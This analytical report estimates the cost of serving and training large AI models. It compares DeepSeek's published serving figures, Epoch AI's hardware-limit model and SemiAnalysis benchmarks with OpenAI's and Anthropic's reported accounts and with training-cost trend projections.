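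With half the traffic, the $3.53 rent and no cache hits, serving would have cost $2.82 per million output tokens. If every customer had paid R1's prices, including the full price for all input, revenue would have been $4.18 per million output tokens. The profit would have been 48% of the cost, compared with 545% in DeepSeek's accounts.

Small operators can't match DeepSeek's costs by renting a few of the same GPUs. DeepSeek spreads the model's experts over 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decoding, so the smallest complete system of this design has 176 GPUs and costs $8,448 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. An operator serving a billion output tokens a day, 0.6% of DeepSeek's volume, would pay at least $8.45 per million output tokens.

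*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that serving R1 in small batches, to 16 users on one eight-H100 server, costs about $21 per million output tokens, 40 times DeepSeek's figure. If each user received 21 tokens a second, the server would generate 336 tokens a second. The paper argues for a rival chip that works well with few users, so it compares the two chips under conditions where GPUs do worst.

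Output speed also depends on the length of the requests. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists benchmarks of R1 on H100s with output speeds of 1,300 tokens a second for 500-token inputs and 2,000-token replies, and 378 for 5,000-token inputs and 500-token replies. DeepSeek's servers, including those used for prefill, averaged about 8,600. A cost per token taken from a benchmark can therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 for a large service, even if the benchmark uses the same model and nearly the same chip.

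### Estimating the cost from hardware limits

Erdil's model, which Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates how fast the hardware could possibly serve a model, without using data from any company's servers. It starts with a single GPU:

time per token = the larger of p × N / B and 2 × N × b / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, B the speed at which the GPU reads its memory, b the batch size and C the calculations it does per second. The first term is the time to load the model, which is the same for any batch. The second is the time for arithmetic, about two calculations per parameter for each conversation. The cheapest batch that doesn't slow anyone down makes the two equal:

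b = p × C / (2 × B)

An H100 does 10^15 16-bit calculations a second and reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory. With two bytes per parameter, the best batch is about 300 conversations. In a smaller batch, the processors sit idle while parameters load from memory. A larger batch makes users wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

Large models need many GPUs, which have to exchange data for every token. The full cost model therefore adds the time to send data between chips, a fixed delay for starting each exchange (several microseconds for common operations), and the time to read the KV cache. A program then tries many batch sizes and GPU counts to find the lowest cost at each reply speed.

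Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* explains why nobody serves large models at thousands of tokens a second. Without fixed delays, operators could add GPUs to quadruple the speed for each doubling of the cost per token. In practice, extra GPUs eventually make replies slower because more chips have to wait for one another. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 can reach at most 215 tokens a second on H100s, using 14 GPUs.

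The table gives Erdil's estimates at $2 per H100-hour.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | GPUs | Batch | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

For DeepSeek-V3, a batch of 247 requests at 116 tokens a second each produces 28,700 tokens a second, or 531 per GPU across 54 GPUs. That is 1.9 million tokens per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost $1.05, close to the $1.10 in the table.

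The speeds in the table depend on how much customers will pay for faster replies. Erdil assumed that a token's value to customers rises with the fourth power of its speed, though a power of about three fitted market data better. Customers who care less about speed would choose a slower, cheaper point on the same curve. DeepSeek's service ran at less than a fifth of the speed in the table and cost $0.30 per million output tokens, a little over a quarter of the table's cost. The two figures are reasonably consistent, given that one comes from chip specifications and the other from DeepSeek's servers.

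Erdil's method also gives a minimum cost. If arithmetic were the only limit and an H100 ran at 70% of its peak 8-bit speed, which Erdil considers sustainable, running DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would cost $0.03 per million tokens. Attending to 5,000 tokens of context roughly doubles the arithmetic, which raises the minimum to $0.06. DeepSeek's output cost five times as much, so most of the chips' arithmetic capacity went unused even in a very efficient system.

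Long contexts can cost far more. Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, stores about 360 kilobytes in the cache for every token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the GPUs read 36 gigabytes for each new token. At 3.3 terabytes a second, doing this for a million new tokens takes about three hours, which costs $6.06 at $2 per GPU-hour. Batching doesn't help, because each conversation has its own cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading its cache for a million new tokens at that context length would cost about $1.

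Erdil's model has some support from market data. It predicted that no host could serve Llama 3 70B as quickly and cheaply as the leading one did without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Adding speculative decoding roughly halved the predicted time per token and made the prediction consistent with the market data. This explanation is plausible because many hosts use the method, but Erdil's model is harder to prove wrong if a mismatch can be explained by adding a technique.

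### Measuring the cost with a benchmark

SemiAnalysis instead measures how many tokens real systems produce. Its benchmark, launched as InferenceMAX in October 2025 and later renamed InferenceX, runs open models on close to 1,000 chips and varies the batch size to find the throughput at each reply speed. SemiAnalysis then divides its estimate of the hourly cost of owning a GPU by the tokens the GPU produced in that hour.

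Faster replies cost much more to serve in these measurements. Patel and colleagues found that R1's output on B200s cost about $0.56 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second for each user and about $4 at 125. At SemiAnalysis's ownership cost of $1.95 per hour for a B200, these figures work out to about 19 simultaneous replies per GPU at the slower speed and about one at the faster speed. On the older H200, the cost rose from $0.93 at 59 tokens a second to $9.94 at 136.

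Newer hardware lowers the cost most when replies are fast. For replies at 54 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost per million tokens, counting both input and output, of $0.59 on H100s and $0.082 on GB200 racks. Counted the same way, DeepSeek's day cost $0.11 per million tokens on chips similar to the H100, but its replies came at less than half that speed and over half of its input was cached.

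Later results cover newer models and more realistic workloads. The R1 rows below count only output tokens, and each DeepSeek V4 Pro test uses 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Model | Chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | B300 | 95 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 95 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B300 | 167 | $0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 167 | $0.14 |
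| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | B300 | 200 | $1.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | GB300 | 200 | $2.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | GB200 | 200 | $5.92 |
| GLM-5.3 as a coding agent, November 2026 | B200 | 100 | $0.029 |
| GLM-5.3 as a coding agent, November 2026 | AMD MI355X | 100 | $0.028 |

SemiAnalysis published the R1 figures in its comparison of the B300 and GB300, the V4 Pro figures in *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* and the GLM-5.3 figures in *Agentic inference costs*. The GB300 rack has fast connections linking 72 GPUs, compared with eight in a B300 server. It is cheaper for R1 but more expensive for V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second, where batches are small and those connections matter less.

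Vera Rubin racks have their largest cost advantage over GB200 racks when replies are fast. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate that owning a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for a GB200, which is close to the $2.00 from Epoch AI's data-centre model. CoreWeave's tests of R1 on an early Rubin rack imply that an output token costs about 1.5 times as much on a GB200 as on Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and three times as much at 200 to 250. Because a Rubin GPU costs almost twice as much an hour, even the 1.5-fold saving requires it to produce nearly three times as many tokens an hour.

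The very low GLM-5.3 figures come from a different kind of workload. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis introduced AgentX, a test based on 393 recordings of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In tests with DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026, *AgentX*). An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so more than 95% of the input can come from the cache.

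At $0.029 per million tokens of every kind, a request of median length costs about a quarter of a cent. Dividing that cost by the request's 413 output tokens gives about $6 per million output tokens. The calculation is rough because it uses medians and assumes that the benchmark counts cached tokens, but it shows that a published "cost per million tokens" means little unless we know which tokens it counts.

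For agents, caching also affects cost more than the GPU price does, the reverse of DeepSeek's day. Without the cache, prefill work would be at least 20 times as large, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Memory capacity therefore limits how many agents a server can handle. With 384 simultaneous sessions, a B300 server read 91% of the input from its HBM. A B200 server with about half as many sessions read only 73% from HBM and fetched almost 20% from slower memory.

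Software improvements quickly make these measurements out of date, so a cost measured just after a new model or chip comes out is usually too high. The cost of GLM-5.3 on a B200 fell 53% in about six weeks to November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that AMD's engineers achieved a more than hundredfold improvement on DeepSeek V4 within 26 days of its release. Multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model, cut the cost of R1 on a GB300 rack from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens a second.

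The benchmark can also be too optimistic, because it assumes the servers are always full. Patel and colleagues used it to estimate the margin of Crusoe, a cloud company that was selling R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. They put Crusoe's costs at no more than $0.226 and $2.955, which gives gross margins of up to 83% on input and 45% on output. If Crusoe's servers were only half full, a million output tokens would cost it $5.91, more than its price.

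Erdil's method estimates from hardware limits, so it works for chips that nobody has tested. SemiAnalysis's benchmarks measure what today's software achieves, and only the operator's own accounts include the real traffic. For R1 and V3, the three agree to within a factor of a few when the reply speed, the cached share and the tokens counted are the same.

### Why closed models are harder

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders must guess the most important input to Erdil's formula. Analysts often substitute an open model. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, because they believe Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 are in the same range. But the number of active parameters matters as much as the total, and so does the design of the cache. DeepSeek V3's cache is a sixth the size of Mistral's per token, although V3 has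 over five times as many parameters.

The batch size is also secret, and a company can serve one model at several speeds. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that is about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues point out that serving R1 on B200s 2.5 times as fast costs about seven times as much, so Anthropic could offer the mode by using smaller batches on the same chips. This comparison can explain the price ratio between the two modes, but it can't be used to work out what either one costs Anthropic.

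Hidden reasoning causes a third problem. Many closed models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users see only a summary or nothing at all. If a model writes 4,500 hidden tokens and a 500-token answer, an analyst who counts only the visible text would underestimate the cost of the answer by a factor of ten, even with the right cost per token. Companies usually report the number of reasoning tokens on the bill, so paying customers can correct for this, but people who estimate a company's total costs from its number of users can't.

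Erdil's $4.53 per million tokens for GPT-4 is one of the few published estimates for a closed model. It relies on the leaked design that Patel and Wong reported. Erdil gave no range, but Erdil's other results suggest one. The $4.53 assumes 16-bit parameters, and switching to 8-bit parameters cut the cost for Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.37. The same proportional saving would bring GPT-4 to about $2.40. Across both precisions and GPU prices of $1.42 to $3.53 an hour, the cost ranges from $1.70 to $8.00, even if the leaked design is right and the servers are always full.

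For newer closed models, Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026) estimates a number of agents instead of a price. It combines the supply of HBM with serving benchmarks and the hourly cost of running an agent, and estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time, or billions based on efficient open models. The frontier range spans a factor of five, so the hardware cost per agent is uncertain by the same factor.

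## Checking the models against OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders must guess the size and batching of closed models, but they can compare their estimates with the companies' total spending. OpenAI's spending has reached the public through leaks and press reports. Anthropic disclosed its spending when it applied to sell shares in October 2026. Neither company has published the cost of a single model or token, but the totals limit what the component estimates can add up to.

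### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing bill from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded a $1 billion expense for research computing, which it was amortising over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing that year and expensed half of it. That would make the whole bill $6.8 billion, including $5 billion for training and research. Epoch AI doesn't separate those two because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company tells them apart.

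The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they rely on a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI thinks they are roughly right. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave it a believable margin of about 50%.

To estimate how much OpenAI spent on final training runs, Epoch AI gave a low and a high estimate for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The table shows the geometric midpoint of each range. The cost of GPT-4.5 is based on the probable number of chips and days its training took. The costs of the other models assume a price of $2 per H100-hour and chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

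| Model | Epoch AI's range for the final run | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | $392 million |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10^25 calculations | $31 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10^24 to 10^26 calculations | $14 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 calculations | $4 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | $3 million |
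| The o-series reasoning models | 1% to 30% of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | $2 million |
| Total | | About $450 million |

Final runs therefore took about 9% of the $5 billion, so OpenAI spent about 11 times as much on training and research as on the final runs. The ratio is 9 if OpenAI amortised its research over one year and 13 if it used three. If every true value is at the high end of its range, which is very unlikely, the ratio falls to 3.

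Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run. For OpenAI's spending to fit a multiplier of 4, about $3.2 billion of the $5 billion must have gone to models that were released later or not at all. That is possible because a company with a fast-growing budget spends heavily on next year's models while it releases this year's. The study's median of 2.2 is harder to defend, since it would mean that 80% of the money went to such models.

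The result is similar for GPT-4. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, five to seven times what it would have cost to rent the hardware for the final training run. The ratio for research alone was lower, because the $416 million includes data and the cost of serving customers.

A multiplier of 2 to 4 may still be right for a project that builds one model and stops, as BLOOM's developers did. About 10 is a better guess for a company that always has the next model in development.

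The final training runs and the $1.8 billion of inference together made up a third of OpenAI's computing bill. The other two-thirds went to work such as experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. A component model can estimate the hourly cost of that work as well as it can for any other work, but outsiders have no way to find out how many hours were used.

### OpenAI's 2025 statement

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, summarises the reported figures as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

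Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing. If all of that was for computing, OpenAI earned about 77 cents for each dollar of computing it bought from Microsoft. Its actual computing bill could be higher, because it also buys from other suppliers, or lower, because some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things.

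OpenAI's net loss of $60.4 billion has little to do with the cost of AI. Most of the gap between it and the operating loss comes from changes in the value of financial instruments that investors hold. When the company's value rises, it records a charge, although no money leaves the company. Similar revaluations made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Comparing a component estimate with either net loss would therefore wrongly suggest that the estimate misses most of the cost.

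### Anthropic's 2026 filings

Anthropic gave investors much better figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public. It reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In an amended filing in November, it reported another $9.863 billion for the third quarter.

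The next table splits the first half into quarters by working backwards from the growth rates that Cape Fear Advisors took from the amended filing.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

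Anthropic collected less than 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic attributes the drop in the third quarter to $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, the kind it rents from SpaceX.

Computing made up a little over half of the company's operating costs in the third quarter. Those costs totaled $17.5 billion, which is revenue plus the $567 million operating loss. The staff figure comes from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), and the last cost is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.

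| Third quarter of 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.86 billion | 56% |
| Matching of donations, a non-cash charge | $2.0 billion | 11% |
| Staff | $1.71 billion | 10% |
| Everything else | $3.95 billion | 23% |
| Total | $17.52 billion | |

Staff made up a much smaller share of costs at Anthropic than in the 2024 study of training costs, where pay was 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four older models. If Anthropic used about three-quarters of its computing for research and training, staff accounted for 19% of the combined cost of staff and research computing, even with salespeople and managers included. Without stock-based pay, the share was 8%, compared with 19% to 33% in the study. Computing budgets have grown much faster than payrolls, so applying the old shares to a 2026 model will overestimate the cost of staff.

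### How much of the computing serves customers

Anthropic counts the cost of generating customers' tokens as a cost of revenue, and the cost of building future models as research and development. The cost of revenue for tokens was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If all of that was computing, it was 27% of Anthropic's computing bill, which agrees with the estimate of less than a third in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Inference was a similar share of OpenAI's bill in 2024, at 26%.

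Kahn reports that the $2.4 billion was 135% more than a year earlier, which implies about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of the computing bill at the time. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, so the cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 15 cents in early 2026.

The 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is a gross margin, equivalent to costs of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's inference margin rose from 38% to over 70% within a few months of 2026. Either that estimate was too low for much of the period or it included costs that Anthropic leaves out of its gross margin.

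The second explanation is plausible, because companies have some choice in how they divide costs between serving and research. A company might treat free users' tokens as a marketing cost because they generate no revenue. Chips reserved for peak demand could count as serving or, if they run experiments at night, as research.

Serving cost depends on how spare capacity is counted. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, paying for its peak number of servers all day would have raised the cost by 23%. If Anthropic's demand varied as much and its serving cost included only average use, counting peak use instead would raise that cost to about $2.9 billion and the share to 33%. Anthropic runs software that moves work between different chips and cloud companies, as Forlini reports, so much of its capacity probably handles both training and inference.

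Revenue also depends on an accounting choice. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic books its sales through cloud companies' marketplaces gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. A company that counted only what it received would report less revenue for the same tokens. In the extreme case where all $3.95 billion of "everything else" in the third quarter was the cloud companies' cut, subtracting it would lower Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute from $1.72 to $1.32.

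### Two gigawatts for half a year

Anthropic's accounts can test Epoch AI's data-centre model, which puts the cost of owning computing capacity at $8.5 million per megawatt a year. If Anthropic used two gigawatts throughout the first half of 2026, the model gives

2,000 MW × $8.5 million × 0.5 = $8.5 billion

Anthropic reported $8.945 billion, only 5% more. The agreement is much less impressive than it looks, because two gigawatts is a round guess.

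Most published figures for Anthropic's capacity describe contracts for later years. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027. If all 8.5 gigawatts had been running, the model would give $36 billion for the half-year, four times the actual bill.

The best published figure for capacity that could have been running is "more than a gigawatt" of Google's chips, which Cape Fear Advisors takes from press reports of an October 2025 deal. One gigawatt for half a year costs $4.25 billion in the model. Adding two months of the roughly 515 megawatts that Anthropic rents at the Colossus sites brings the total to $5.0 billion, 56% of the reported expense. The other $3.9 billion would pay for about 0.9 gigawatts from Amazon, Microsoft and smaller suppliers. That capacity is believable, but it is inferred only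 from the remaining expense, and the press reports don't establish how much of Google's gigawatt was running by June.

Suppliers' filings are of limited help and are most informative about smaller deals. TeraWulf, for example, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Google and Amazon include their much larger arrangements with Anthropic in company-wide totals. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings.

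### Why the match is partly luck

Anthropic rents nearly all its capacity. According to Tully, its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, enough to build about 13 megawatts at Epoch AI's prices. The model calculates the annual cost for an owner that needs a 7% return, and a tenant should pay more than that cost. If the owner wants 15.6%, the return SemiAnalysis assumed for a neocloud, the cost rises to about $10 million per megawatt a year before any allowance for idle time or scarcity.

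Market rents suggest the same thing. Dylan Patel puts 2026 rents at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, and the $2 per H100-hour that Epoch AI used for OpenAI works out to about $14 million. At Patel's prices, two gigawatts for half a year would cost $10 billion to $15 billion. The model's $8.5 billion therefore matches the accounts only if Anthropic paid well below the market rate or had less than two gigawatts.

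Several things could have lowered Anthropic's bill. Much of its capacity uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, while Epoch AI's model assumes Nvidia racks. On Bernstein's figures, Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the cost of a gigawatt. Removing all of it would lower the yearly cost to about $6 million per megawatt, but the real saving is smaller because the companies that help make Google's and Amazon's chips also take a margin. Google, Amazon and Microsoft may also accept lower rent from Anthropic because they own stakes in it and gain from its growth.

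If the two gigawatts covered whole sites and not just the computing equipment, the equipment would account for about 1.4 gigawatts and cost $6.1 billion.

The third quarter is a harder test. The table divides each quarter's expense, converted to a yearly rate, by three prices per megawatt.

| 2026 | Compute expense | Capacity at $8.5 million | At $10 million | At $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
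| First quarter | $3.4 billion | 1.6 GW | 1.4 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Second quarter | $5.6 billion | 2.6 GW | 2.2 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Third quarter | $9.9 billion | 4.6 GW | 3.9 GW | 2.6 GW |

The model fits every quarter only if Anthropic's capacity nearly tripled in six months, to 4.6 gigawatts. Splitting the third quarter's computing costs by type of contract gives a more believable estimate. At the $29 million per megawatt that Anthropic pays at Colossus, the $5.0 billion of short-term computing buys about 0.7 gigawatts. At Patel's prices, the other $4.9 billion buys 1.3 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic would then have had 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts. The model puts the quarterly cost of that capacity at $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion, about half of what Anthropic reported.

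The model may estimate an owner's costs well and still not match the accounts, because the accounts record rents. The first-half match probably came from errors in opposite directions, with cheaper chips and early contracts offsetting the compute providers' margins. That offset disappeared once Anthropic had to buy a lot of capacity quickly.

### Costs that the accounts don't separate

Research spending isn't enough to work out what any one model cost. Anthropic's computing costs for the first half were $6.5 billion after subtracting the $2.4 billion for customers' tokens. If research and training together cost 11 times as much as final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, the final runs cost about $600 million. With the older multiplier of 2.2, they would have cost $3.0 billion. The accounts are consistent with both estimates. They also record research when it happens, so the $6.5 billion includes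 work on models that Anthropic would release much later.

The accounts don't give a cost per token either, because the reported expense combines input, output and cached tokens for every model at every speed. They do imply an upper limit on the average. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. If the $2.4 billion includes all the computing that served those customers, their tokens cost Anthropic at most 18 cents per dollar of sales on average, or about $1.80 per million for tokens that sell at $10 per million. The limit can't be applied to a particular model, since some may have much higher margins than others.

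Subscriptions must be profitable on the same definition, because the other $3.2 billion of revenue, which includes individual subscriptions, exceeds the cost of serving all customers. Heavy users may still cost more than they pay, and lighter users would make up the difference.

Some costs of running a company's models appear in another company's accounts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot and for customers of its Azure cloud. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion of inference in 2024 excludes this computing, which it calls significant but possibly smaller than OpenAI's own. If so, dividing the $1.8 billion by every token that OpenAI's models generated, including those Microsoft served, would give too low a cost per token.

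Partners also carry risks that Anthropic would otherwise pay for. A group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Dina reports that Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. If the guarantee lowers the interest rate by, for illustration, one percentage point, it saves about $630 million a year at first, and Anthropic benefits through lower rent.

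Leasing chips could make future accounts harder to compare with a component model. Anthropic plans equipment leases totaling $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Depending on how Anthropic classifies the leases, the interest may appear as a financing cost instead of a computing cost. At 7%, it would average about $5.5 billion a year, all of which Epoch AI's model includes in the cost of the hardware.

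## How spending extrapolations compare with component estimates

Company accounts cover only past periods, so anyone planning a power line, a regulation or an investment needs forecasts, which usually extend an earlier trend. The best-known projection of this kind, by Cottier and colleagues, has the cost of frontier training runs growing 2.4-fold a year and reaching about $1 billion by the start of 2027, now only weeks away.

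### The line behind the 2.4x figure

Cottier and colleagues took 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it came out. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's cost:

log₁₀(cost) = constant + 0.38 × years

The base-10 logarithm of cost rises by 0.38 each year, so cost grows about 2.4-fold a year and doubles about every nine months. The 90% interval for the yearly multiplier is 2.0 to 2.9. Release dates account for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost (R-squared = 0.58). The rest arises because some developers spent far more than others at about the same time.

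Each of the 41 points is a component estimate, so the top-down projection depends on bottom-up work. The slope is more reliable than the points because it doesn't change when an omission, such as leaving out the building, lowers every estimate by the same proportion. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

Errors that affect only some models can change the slope of the trend line. The study had to estimate what Google's TPUs cost. Excluding the models that depend on those estimates leaves 22, whose costs grow about 3-fold a year, and raises R-squared to 0.77. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 45 models and also found 2.4-fold annual growth.

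The $1 billion projection does not start from the fitted line. It starts from GPT-4, the most expensive model in the data, and runs for 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The same calculation gives $560 million at the low end of the 90% interval and $2.3 billion at the high end. The projection also assumes that the most expensive model's cost grows as fast as that of a typical top-ten model, an assumption the regression doesn't test.

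### Scoring the projection

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run over time, using amortised costs from Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million. The trend gives $740 million for that month. A tenfold rise over 40 months is growth of 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of the study's interval.

A year earlier, by contrast, Grok 4's estimated cost was well above the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the model, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train, or about $460 million in the 2023 dollars that Poleg uses. The trend value for that month was only $310 million. Epoch AI's guide to its data lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If it still holds the record, the line on the chart has been flat since mid-2025.

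Part of that early lead came from a change in method. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million, whether it assumed the chips were rented at about $2 an hour or spread their purchase price over their useful life. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 works out to only 70 cents per chip-hour. A fairer comparison starts from the $63 million to $83 million that renting the chips for GPT-4 would have cost, and uses the 2.5-fold growth that the study found for rental costs.

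| Month | Trend from $40 million | Trend from GPT-4's rental cost | Outside estimate of a leading run |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $210 million | $370 to $480 million | GPT-4.5, about $390 million |
| July 2025 | $310 million | $530 to $700 million | Grok 4, about $490 million |
| July 2026 | $740 million | $1.3 to $1.8 billion | Grok 4, if it is still the record |

Measured by rental cost, the spending trend was right for GPT-4.5 and slightly high for Grok 4. By July 2026 it was about three times too high, unless a developer had trained a more expensive model whose cost outsiders couldn't estimate.

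The Grok 4 estimate is also shaky. It assumes 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI derived largely from xAI's public statements and describes as very uncertain. Epoch AI also puts the run at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. For both to be right, each chip must have averaged 57% of its 16-bit peak, well above the 34% to 42% estimated for GPT-4. At 40% of peak, the run would have taken 350 million H100-hours and cost about $700 million.

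Estimates for other companies' models are weaker still. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI rates only nine of these estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine are for models from those three companies.

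When developers disclosed too little about a model's training computation, Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose computation it knew. In tests on known models, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 calculations, about a quarter of the number implied by the likely size of the cluster and length of the run.

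The database has fields for these uncertainties, but Poleg's chart can't show them. DataHub's *All AI Models* lists the fields, which include upper and lower bounds on computation but only a single figure for cost. Poleg warns that the database has cost estimates for only some models, so the record may change as Epoch AI adds more.

Based on public information, the $1 billion projection is on track to be off by a factor of about two. That is a fairly small error for a forecast of 28 times GPT-4's cost, and an undisclosed run could still make it correct.

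### Spending moved away from the final run

The regression uses only models released before 2024, and developers have since changed how they train. OpenAI increased pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. Developers turned instead to reinforcement learning on models they had already pre-trained.

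Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the methods that appeared around September 2024, the developer could match that model's performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a cheaper training run, and GPT-5 probably came from such a run. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for.

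Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much computation as it did, while the computation used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. The regression tracks the most computation-heavy models, which used to be roughly the same models as the best ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller rivals.

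Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training computation about tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon make up much of the cost of a run, so further growth would require a bigger budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's secrecy makes that hard to check.

Total spending on research and training has kept growing. Epoch AI's figures put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's total compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4-fold growth a year, compared with about 3-fold for OpenAI. Both grew faster than the 2.4-fold annual trend for final runs.

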